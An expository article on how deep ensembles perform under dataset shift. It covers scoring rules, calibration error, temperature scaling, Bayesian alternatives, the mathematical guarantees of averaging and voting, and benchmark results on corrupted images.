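# Deep ensembles under dataset shift: accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

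## What deep ensembles, dataset shift and calibration are

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task. Its predicted probability for each class is the average of the members' probabilities. The members share a dataset and usually an architecture, but they differ because each training run has its own seed, a number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

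Engineers build ensembles partly to improve accuracy and partly because a single network's probabilities are often unreliable. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the classifier is right. If a network assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, anyone who relies on that figure will take more risk than they realize. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is later used on. It can make calibration worse, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or snow covers the roads in camera images. Whether ensembles handle shift better than the alternatives has to be tested, and the answer depends on the kind of shift and the score used to compare them.

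### The 2017 recipe

Researchers had long combined networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the same device as a way to estimate uncertainty. (Later papers usually cite the 2017 conference version.)

The first step in their recipe is to use a proper scoring rule as the training loss. Let $S(p,q)$ be the expected score of predicted probabilities $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$, with higher scores being better. The rule is proper if $S(p,q) \le S(q,q)$, with equality only when $p = q$, so the true probabilities get the best score on average. The usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, already meets this condition, so most classifiers need no change to their loss.

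The next step is to train $M$ networks independently on all the data, each with its own random initial weights and shuffled data order. The recommended default is $M = 5$. Older ensemble methods often used bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training set. A resample of $N$ examples, drawn with replacement from $N$, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, since $1-(1-1/N)^N$ approaches $1-1/e$. Neural networks do better with more data, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random initialisation and shuffling gave enough variety by themselves.

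The last step is a plain average with equal weights:

$$\bar p(k) = \frac{p_1(k) + p_2(k) + \dots + p_M(k)}{M},$$

where $p_m(k)$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$ for the input in question.

For regression, where the target is a number, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with those parameters. The ensemble then reports

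$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 .$$

The second formula equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, so the error bars widen where those means differ more.

The original method also included adversarial training as an optional step. For each training input $x$, one computes the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves $x$ a small step that way (1% of the input's range), and trains on the altered copy with the label unchanged. This was meant to smooth the predicted probabilities around the training points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it helped at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Later work has mostly dropped this step. For example, the survey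 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes deep ensembles without it.

As for tests, the 2017 paper covered ten regression datasets, where five-network ensembles matched or beat two approximate Bayesian methods on likelihood but sometimes lost on plain squared error. On the energy dataset the root mean squared error was 2.09, against 1.66 for Monte Carlo dropout (a rival described below), while the negative log-likelihood was 1.38 against 1.99. The authors put this down to the loss, which optimises likelihood. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network misclassified 22.2% of test images, five together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. Nearly nine tenths of the gain from ten networks had arrived by the fifth. (Mathematics guarantees part of such gains in the probabilistic scores, on any data.)

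The paper also tested networks on inputs from classes absent in training. Networks trained on digits received images of letters, networks trained on house numbers received photographs of objects, and networks trained on dogs received the rest of ImageNet. As the ensemble grew, its averaged probabilities on these inputs became more spread out across the classes. Monte Carlo dropout still made confident predictions on some of the letters and objects. In all these classification tests, the correct answer was not among the available classes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, later ran the first large comparison on inputs that had changed but still belonged to one of the training classes.

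### Kinds of dataset shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels is $p(x,y)$ in training and $q(x,y)$ in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies dataset shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, so $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ becomes $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. Label shift changes how common the classes are but not what each class looks like, so $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ becomes $p(x\mid y)\,q(y)$. This happens to a diagnostic model when an epidemic makes one disease far more frequent without altering its symptoms. Concept shift changes the relation itself, from $p(y\mid x)$ to $q(y\mid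 x)$; *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) mentions a sudden change in loan policy. In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions change, from $\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x,y)$ to $\sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(x,y)$, as when a speech recogniser trained mostly on adults is used in a primary school.

Real cases rarely fit neatly into one type of shift. The credit-scoring paper classifies rising wages as covariate shift and notes that a model based on income may slowly fail as the economy grows. But if a given income comes to imply a different chance of repayment, the relation between income and repayment has changed too. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), one also cannot use data alone to distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

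*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. Each ensemble member's output depends only on the input. If the correct labels change but the inputs keep their old distribution, the ensemble's predictions, confidence and disagreement also keep their old distributions, so nobody could detect the change from the outputs.

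Shifted data, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, still belong to one of the training classes, so one can measure accuracy on them and check whether confidence falls along with it. An out-of-distribution input, in the narrow sense, belongs to none of the classes, such as a house number shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Accuracy has no meaning for these inputs, so Ovadia and colleagues looked only at whether the predicted probabilities spread out. Papers often use "out-of-distribution" for both situations, although a method can do well in one and badly in the other.

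### Scoring the probabilities

Take $n$ test examples with true labels $y_i$, and let $p_i(k)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on example $i$. Its predicted class $\hat y_i$ is the one with the largest probability. Three of the four common scores are simple averages:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[\hat y_i = y_i], \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i),$$

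$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(p_i(k) - \mathbf 1[y_i = k]\right)^2 .$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. NLL penalizes confident errors more heavily. An example's NLL is 4.6 if the true class gets probability 0.01 and 9.2 if it gets 0.0001, with no upper limit, while its Brier score never exceeds 2. A few confident errors can therefore dominate an NLL comparison. Some papers, including the 2017 ensemble paper, also divide the Brier score by the number of classes $K$, which is why that paper reports 0.000317 rather than 0.317 for one ImageNet network.

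Calibration needs a different kind of score, since a single prediction is simply right or wrong. A perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies $P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = c) = c$ for every confidence level $c$: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates the departure from this ideal. One sorts the predictions by confidence into bins $B_1,\dots,B_J$, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights the gaps by bin size:

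$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\right| .$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized ECE in deep learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, using 15 bins of equal width. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9% and a far more accurate 110-layer one had 16.5%. They concluded that modern networks had become overconfident, but that conclusion is now dated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which found that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

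ECE alone can be very misleading. Suppose 60% of test cases are benign and 40% malignant, and a model assigns those two probabilities to every patient. Its ECE is zero because its confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time, but it is useless because its predictions don't distinguish between patients. A second model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a worse ECE, 5%, but better scores on the other two metrics. Its NLL is 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the first model, and its Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.48.

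ECE also has subtler faults. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider cases whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. Without bins, a forecaster who reports every true probability gets an ECE of at least one third on a finite sample, because no two forecasts coincide and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Always reporting one half reduces the error to sampling noise. ECE can also jump when predictions barely change. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a model assigns probability one half to each of two inputs, one always positive and the other always negative, and has zero error. Moving each prediction slightly toward its true outcome raises the ECE to almost one half. Binning reduces these effects but does not eliminate them.

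ECE still has some value. *JUCAL* (2026) gives most weight to proper scores in its evaluation, but it treats a very high ECE as a sign of inaccurate uncertainty estimates. A difference of about a point between two methods, however, means little without accuracy and a proper score alongside it.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest repair for overconfidence leaves the network alone and rescales its outputs. A classifier first computes a raw number $z_k$ for each class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before that step:

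$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities toward uniform, and one below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also warn that if the network makes no mistakes on a small held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes confidence to 100%.

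Temperature scaling works very well when the held-out data resemble the test data. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They explicitly assumed that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. Dataset shift occurs when that assumption fails, and a temperature fitted to clean images does not change when the test images are foggy.

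### The Bayesian alternatives

Deep ensembles entered a field that mostly approached uncertainty through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights $w$, updates it on the data $\mathcal D$ to a posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal D)$, and predicts by averaging over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal D)\, dw .$$

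Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Five approximations recur in comparisons with ensembles.

Dropout switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. For Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) also kept it on at prediction time, so that repeated passes over one input give different outputs, which are then averaged. Their paper, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related model, a deep Gaussian process.

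Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and training brings that distribution as close to the posterior as possible. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a widely used version that trains with ordinary backpropagation. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the number of parameters doubles because each weight needs a mean and a variance.

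The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. If the loss is flat in some direction, the data leave that combination of weights uncertain. The full curvature matrix is too large for modern networks, and choosing a tractable approximation to it is the main difficulty, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). *Laplace Redux* (2021) collected variants that need little compute and work on pretrained models.

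SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also uses a Gaussian, but fits it to the weights that gradient descent passes through late in one training run. It then averages the predictions of networks sampled from this Gaussian. The sampled networks are all near a single solution.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weight settings from the posterior itself by simulating a particle that moves over the loss surface. Its samples are exact given unlimited time. It needs so much computation that researchers mainly use it with deep networks as a reference for checking faster approximations.

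### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

An average hides something that the individual members reveal. If two networks both assign 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the average is 50–50. If one assigns 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog", the average is again 50–50. Entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_k p(k)\log p(k)$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it divides into two parts that separate these cases:

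$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p),$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{r(k)}$ measures how far $p$ lies from $r$. The identity is exact: expand the logarithm in the last term and use the fact that the $p_m$ average to $\bar p$. In the first case above, all of the entropy (0.69) sits in the average member entropy. In the second, all of it is disagreement. This disagreement term also goes by the name of mutual information, and multiplied by $M$ it is the disagreement measure that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used to find unusual digits.

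Average member entropy is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the data themselves, and disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could remove. On this reading, disagreement should rise under shift. However, the mathematical identity does not itself establish this interpretation. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention" because the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty, depending on the model class and the input features.

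Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether the two terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and whether the two uncertainties should add up at all. The disagreement term can be small even when members prefer different classes. If two members give "cat" 60% and 40%, the term is only 0.02, because both sets of probabilities are diffuse; at 90% and 10% it is 0.37. The term is highest when members are certain and contradict one another. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) considers it a defect that complete ignorance does not produce the highest value. It also cites 2025 work in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became almost random once the labels were ambiguous.

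On ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that, for deep ensembles and other methods, the two parts were so strongly correlated that they captured nearly the same thing. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the two uncertainties often do not separate cleanly but still uses mutual information, partly because it has worked well for choosing which examples to label next, catching misclassifications and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

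## What mathematics guarantees about averaging networks

Part of the benefit of a deep ensemble follows from algebra alone. On any test data, shifted or not, the averaged probabilities have an NLL and a Brier score no worse than the average of the members' scores. There is no such guarantee for accuracy or calibration, and the ensemble can still score worse than its best member or a different method.

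### The guarantee for NLL and the Brier score

A convex function is one whose graph curves upward, like $t^2$. By Jensen's inequality, the value of such a function at an average is never larger than the average of its values. Both scores are convex functions of the predicted probabilities. Take one example with true class $y$, and write the label as a vector $e_y$ with a one in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

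$$-\log \bar p(y) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_m(y), \qquad \|\bar p - e_y\|^2 \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|p_m - e_y\|^2 .$$

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that each inequality holds for every example, so it also holds for the average over any set of examples. The derivation doesn't depend on the training data or method, and it holds even if the labels are wrong. If five poor networks are tested on foggy images, their averaged prediction still scores at least as well as the mean of their individual scores.

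Each right-hand side is the expected score of one member picked at random, which is roughly what an engineer gets by training a single network with an arbitrary seed. Training five networks and keeping the best may still give a better score than the ensemble.

For the Brier score, the size of the gain has an exact formula. Write $p_m - e_y$ as $(p_m - \bar p) + (\bar p - e_y)$ and expand the square. The cross terms cancel, because the deviations from $\bar p$ add up to zero, and what remains is

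$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|p_m - e_y\|^2 - \|\bar p - e_y\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|p_m - \bar p\|^2 .$$

The members' mean score minus the ensemble's score equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes. Abe and colleagues print the subtraction in reverse, which would make the variance negative. Krogh and Vedelsby proved the regression version in 1994, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*.

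Suppose there are two classes and three members give the true one probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean of members | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of true class | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| NLL | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The Brier gain is 0.12, which equals the variance summed over the two classes (0.06 each). Member 1 alone would have scored far better than the ensemble, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be.

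If the other class had been the true one, the Brier gain would still be 0.12, because the variance does not depend on the label, but the NLL gain would change from 0.10 to 0.28. In the general formula given by Wood and colleagues, the NLL gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the probabilities for the true class. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities makes the NLL gain independent of the label too, and in this example it is 0.16.

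The ensemble's improvement in Brier score over its average member equals the variance of the members' predictions, so it can be computed exactly from unlabelled data. Computing either score itself requires labels. If a shift raises the mean member score from 0.20 to 0.60 and the variance from 0.05 to 0.15, the improvement triples, but the ensemble's score worsens from 0.15 to 0.45.

In regression, the guarantee for NLL applies to the average of the members' probability densities. The 2017 recipe replaces that average with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, whose NLL can be higher than the members' average NLL. For example, if two members both predict a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the merged Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the true value is 0, its NLL is 0.8 higher than the members' average.

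### Why accuracy has no such guarantee

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a tiny change in the probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The error count is therefore not convex, and Jensen's inequality does not apply. Suppose three members give the true one of two classes probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong. Its Brier score is still better than the members' average, at 0.79 against 0.86.

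A majority vote would have been right in this case. With 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90, the vote is wrong and the average is right.

Wood and colleagues explain that, with two classes, disagreement helps a vote when the majority is right, because the vote corrects the dissenting members' errors, and harms it when the majority is wrong, because the vote discards their correct answers. They also proved that, for any rule of combining members, the resulting change in accuracy depends on the labels. Disagreement on unlabelled shifted images is therefore not enough to show that the ensemble is more accurate than its members.

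### When voting helps

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right. Networks trained on the same data are not independent, so they need a different condition. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) derived one for majority votes. Their results apply only roughly to averaged probabilities, since voting and averaging can choose different classes.

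With no conditions on the members, the vote's error rate can be as high as twice their average. For example, if 50 of 101 networks are perfect and the other 51 are wrong on the same 20% of the images, the average error is 10.1%, but the vote is wrong on 20%.

To exclude such cases, let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a given example. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and one half,

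$$P\big(W \in [t, \tfrac12)\big) \ge P\big(W \in [\tfrac12, 1-t]\big).$$

Theisen and colleagues proved that a competent ensemble's vote is never less accurate than its average member. An ensemble is competent if examples on which the wrong members narrowly miss a majority are at least as common as those on which they narrowly reach one, whatever margin counts as narrow.

How much it helps depends on a ratio. Let $R$ be the rate at which two random members choose different classes, divided by the average error rate, and let $I$ be the fraction of the average error that voting removes. For a competent ensemble with $K$ classes,

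$$R \;\ge\; I \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,R - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

With two classes, the lower bound is $R - 1$. If members are wrong 10% of the time and disagree 15% of the time, $R$ is 1.5 and voting at least halves the error. With ten classes, the lower bound is positive only when $R$ exceeds about 1.44.

Shift usually raises both disagreement and error, so the ratio of disagreement to error can rise or fall. If disagreement triples from 5% to 15% while error rises from 5% to 50%, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.3, so voting can remove at most 30% of the errors.

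Theisen and colleagues checked competence in ensembles of five ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Competence held on the ordinary test images, on a newly collected test set and on several sets of artificially corrupted images. It also held for 25 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on five of seven tasks. The violations on the other two were slight and may be due to the small test sets.

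The gain from voting rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. The ratio was below 1 for BERT on every task. Among the ResNets, it fell below 1 only when the networks fitted their training data perfectly, as large modern networks often do. Theory and experiment both suggest that such networks gain less from voting than random forests, the decision-tree ensembles for which voting is best known.

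Verifying competence on newly shifted data requires labels for that data. The condition also fails if there is any chance of an exact tie, because the left-hand interval is empty at $t = \tfrac12$. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) replaces it with a weaker condition, "semi-competence", that allows ties and still supports the bounds. Five-member ensembles avoid the problem because half of five is not a whole number.

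### Averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble's confidence in its answer is never higher than the members' average confidence in theirs:

$$\max_k \bar p(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_m(k).$$

Each member gives the ensemble's chosen class at most the probability it gives its own top class, so the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence. The two are equal only if all members share a top class. In the example with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the members' confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, because the third member gives the other class a probability of 0.7. Their mean is 0.73, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.6.

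Whether averaging improves calibration depends on how the members' confidence compares with their accuracy. Suppose the members are 90% confident and 80% accurate on average, and the ensemble is 86% confident and 83% accurate. Overconfidence has fallen from ten points to three. If the members were instead perfectly calibrated at 80%, the same changes would produce an ensemble with 76% confidence and 83% accuracy, which is underconfident by seven points. If the members were already underconfident, the ensemble would be even more underconfident.

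Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, then the ensemble must be underconfident.

For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the size of the effect with a score that is positive for overconfident models, negative for underconfident ones and zero for calibrated ones. If $p$ is the predicted probability that $Y = 1$, the score is

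$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb E\big[(\mathbf 1[Y=1] - p)^2 - p(1-p)\big].$$

Averaging lowers this score, relative to the members' mean, by exactly twice the variance of $p$. It improves the two-class Brier score used here, which sums over both classes, by the same amount. Any improvement in the Brier score from averaging therefore comes with an equal loss of confidence, and vice versa.

This suggests why ensembles might do well under shift. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained on 1,000 images became more overconfident on test images further from the training set. If members also disagree more on such images, averaging lowers confidence most on the images where the networks are most overconfident. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the correction is the right size. The same ensemble could be underconfident on clean data and overconfident after a severe shift. *Am I Confused or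 Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño, mainly at short range.

### Errors that all members share

Averaging can only cancel errors on which members differ. For a fixed input and a fixed training set, let $\mu$ be the average prediction over all possible seeds and $v$ the variance around it. Members with independent seeds then have an expected Brier score of

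$$\mathbb E\,\|\bar p - e_y\|^2 = \|\mu - e_y\|^2 + \frac{v}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Five members remove 80% of $v$ and ten remove 90%, so five achieve 89% of the gain from ten. The ImageNet error rates in the 2017 ensemble paper followed the same pattern, although the formula does not strictly apply to error rates.

Wood and colleagues extend this reasoning to many other losses. They also allow for randomness in the training data and for members that depend on one another:

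$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Noise is the part of the error that no model could predict, bias is the error of the typical prediction over repeated training runs, and diversity is the members' expected disagreement with the ensemble. The decomposition requires averaging the members' probabilities for the Brier score and their logits for NLL. If all members belong to one model family, diversity cannot exceed the average variance, and the ensemble has the same bias as its members. In one experiment, thirty regression trees predicted Californian house prices with a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias, so hundreds more trees could have removed only about 0.02.

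Under dataset shift, bias can become the larger problem. If every camel in the training photographs stands on sand, networks trained from all seeds may learn to rely on the sand. They then give the same wrong answer for a camel on grass, and the ensemble is as confident in that answer as they are. Label shift has a similar effect. If a disease rises from 1% to 10% of patients and each network's average predicted probability is 2%, the ensemble's is also 2%.

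Members from different model families can have different biases, and combining them can reduce the ensemble's bias. But more diversity is not always better. When Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger networks on handwritten digits, the small networks were more diverse but had higher loss. Diversity predicted the gain in accuracy almost perfectly when only the number of members changed. In an ensemble of ten trees whose depth varied, it explained only about 59% of the variation, because the quality of the individual trees changed too. A shift also changes the quality of the members, so a rise in their disagreement does not reliably indicate how well the ensemble is performing.

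### Ensembles and one larger model

Adding members is not the only way to shrink the variance between seeds. Making a single model larger can do it too. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, compared the two in random-feature regression, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. The model is

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\, \phi(\omega_i, x).$$

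A random-feature model resembles a network whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights $\omega_i$, so that training adjusts only the output weights $\theta_i$. With more features $D$ than training examples $N$, the model is overparameterized and can fit every example exactly. Training finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. Each ensemble member has its own random features, and all members share the training data.

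Dern and colleagues proved that a member's prediction equals that of an infinitely wide model plus a random error whose mean is zero. Averaging infinitely many members removes the error, so the infinite ensemble makes the same prediction as the infinitely wide model at every input, including shifted ones. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not require the features to follow a Gaussian distribution.

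The argument is less complete for finite budgets. The paper argues that a model's variance is roughly proportional to $1/D$, so $M$ models with $D$ features each should have about the same variance as one model with $MD$ features. Its formal bound on the difference between the two contains a term that does not shrink as the number of features grows, so it does not prove that the difference vanishes.

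In the special case of Gaussian features, the variance is proportional to $1/(D-N-1)$. With six training examples, five models of 200 features have a combined variance proportional to $1/965$, and one model of 1,000 features has $1/993$. With 100 examples, five models of 110 features have $1/45$ and one model of 550 features has $1/449$, so the single model is far more stable. The two variances are nearly equal only when each member has many more features than there are training examples.

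The same theorem implies that the members' variance is the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, because the members' mean is that model. With Gaussian features, the variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of how little the data determine the prediction at an input. Even then, going from 200 to 400 features with the same six examples roughly halves the variance. With the more realistic ReLU features, which replace negative values with zero, the variance and the Bayesian measure differed substantially in how they varied across inputs. These results are a reason to doubt that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

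The proof covers regression with squared error and little or no penalty on large weights. For small penalties, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. The features must not take extreme values too often, and their matrix must almost surely have full rank. ReLU features violate the rank condition, though smooth functions arbitrarily close to them satisfy it. The main difference between the model and real networks is that real networks learn their features during training. Learned features could make a wide network differ from an average of narrow ones in ways the theory does not cover.

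Dern and colleagues also tested small three-layer networks on 12,000 house prices. Ensembles and single networks with equal parameter budgets had similar errors, and their predictions became more alike once the members were overparameterized. In one result that did not fit the theory, two large ensembles made more similar errors to each other than an ensemble and a large network did. The researchers suspected that large networks are less stable to train but did not investigate. They did not test dataset shift, but Abe and colleagues had already compared ensembles with larger image classifiers on shifted photographs.

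## Experiments with gradually corrupted test data

Averaging makes an ensemble less confident than its members, but the algebra does not determine whether confidence falls by the right amount when the data change. Researchers can test this by corrupting the inputs of a labelled test set in increasingly severe steps and measuring accuracy, calibration and the proper scores at each step. Ovadia and colleagues did this in 2019 for seven methods, and later studies have reused their design.

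### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard sets of corrupted photographs. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each ImageNet validation image, one for each of 15 corruption types at five strengths. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

The corruption types fall into four groups. The noise group imitates poor light, the graininess of light and bit errors. The blur group imitates a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera and a camera moving towards its subject. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group consists of altered contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Where possible, the corruption varies between images, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks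 and Dietterich also supplied one spare type per group. They discouraged training on the corruptions because, in earlier work, training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds.

### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues tested a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and variational inference over the weights. They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. For images, they trained 20-layer ResNets on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 data and 50-layer ResNets on uncorrupted ImageNet data, then tested them on 16 corruption types at five strengths, for a total of 80 corrupted test sets per dataset.

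The ensemble had the highest accuracy under corruption. When the corruption was mild, all the methods had similarly small calibration errors. As it grew, calibration worsened for every method, but least for the ensemble. Each cell below gives the median over the corrupted sets, followed by the upper quartile, the value that the worst quarter of the sets exceed. Lower values are better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet Brier |
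|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.425 / 0.747 | 0.733 / 0.914 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.392 / 0.670 | 0.726 / 0.899 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.349 / 0.633 | 0.754 / 0.922 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.299 / 0.572 | 0.667 / 0.835 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | – | 0.363 / 0.604 | – |
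| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.416 / 0.728 | 0.723 / 0.896 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.431 / 0.732 | 0.766 / 0.938 |

(The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but its tabulated values are undivided sums, as in the definition used here.)

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and dropout have nearly the same median ECE, but at the upper quartile the ensemble's is lower, at 0.110 against 0.174. At the lower quartile the ensemble is slightly worse, at 0.031 against 0.021 for dropout and 0.022 for temperature scaling. It is also slightly worse than dropout at the lower quartile on ImageNet, at 0.022 against 0.017. The ensemble's calibration advantage is therefore mainly under heavy corruption. Its small deficit elsewhere could be the underconfidence that averaging produces when members are already well calibrated,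 but ECE cannot confirm this because it does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

The ensemble's advantage is more consistent in Brier score, where it holds at all three quartiles on both datasets. The Brier score also shows a weakness of dropout that ECE does not. On ImageNet, dropout has less than half the single network's median ECE but a worse Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733.

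For CIFAR-10, the table gives a 25th percentile for NLL that is larger than the 75th, so the two labels are evidently swapped. With the labels corrected, the single network has a median of 1.120 and an upper quartile of 2.356, while the ensemble has 0.653 and 1.543. The quartiles are calculated separately for each method, so two numbers in the same column may refer to different corruptions.

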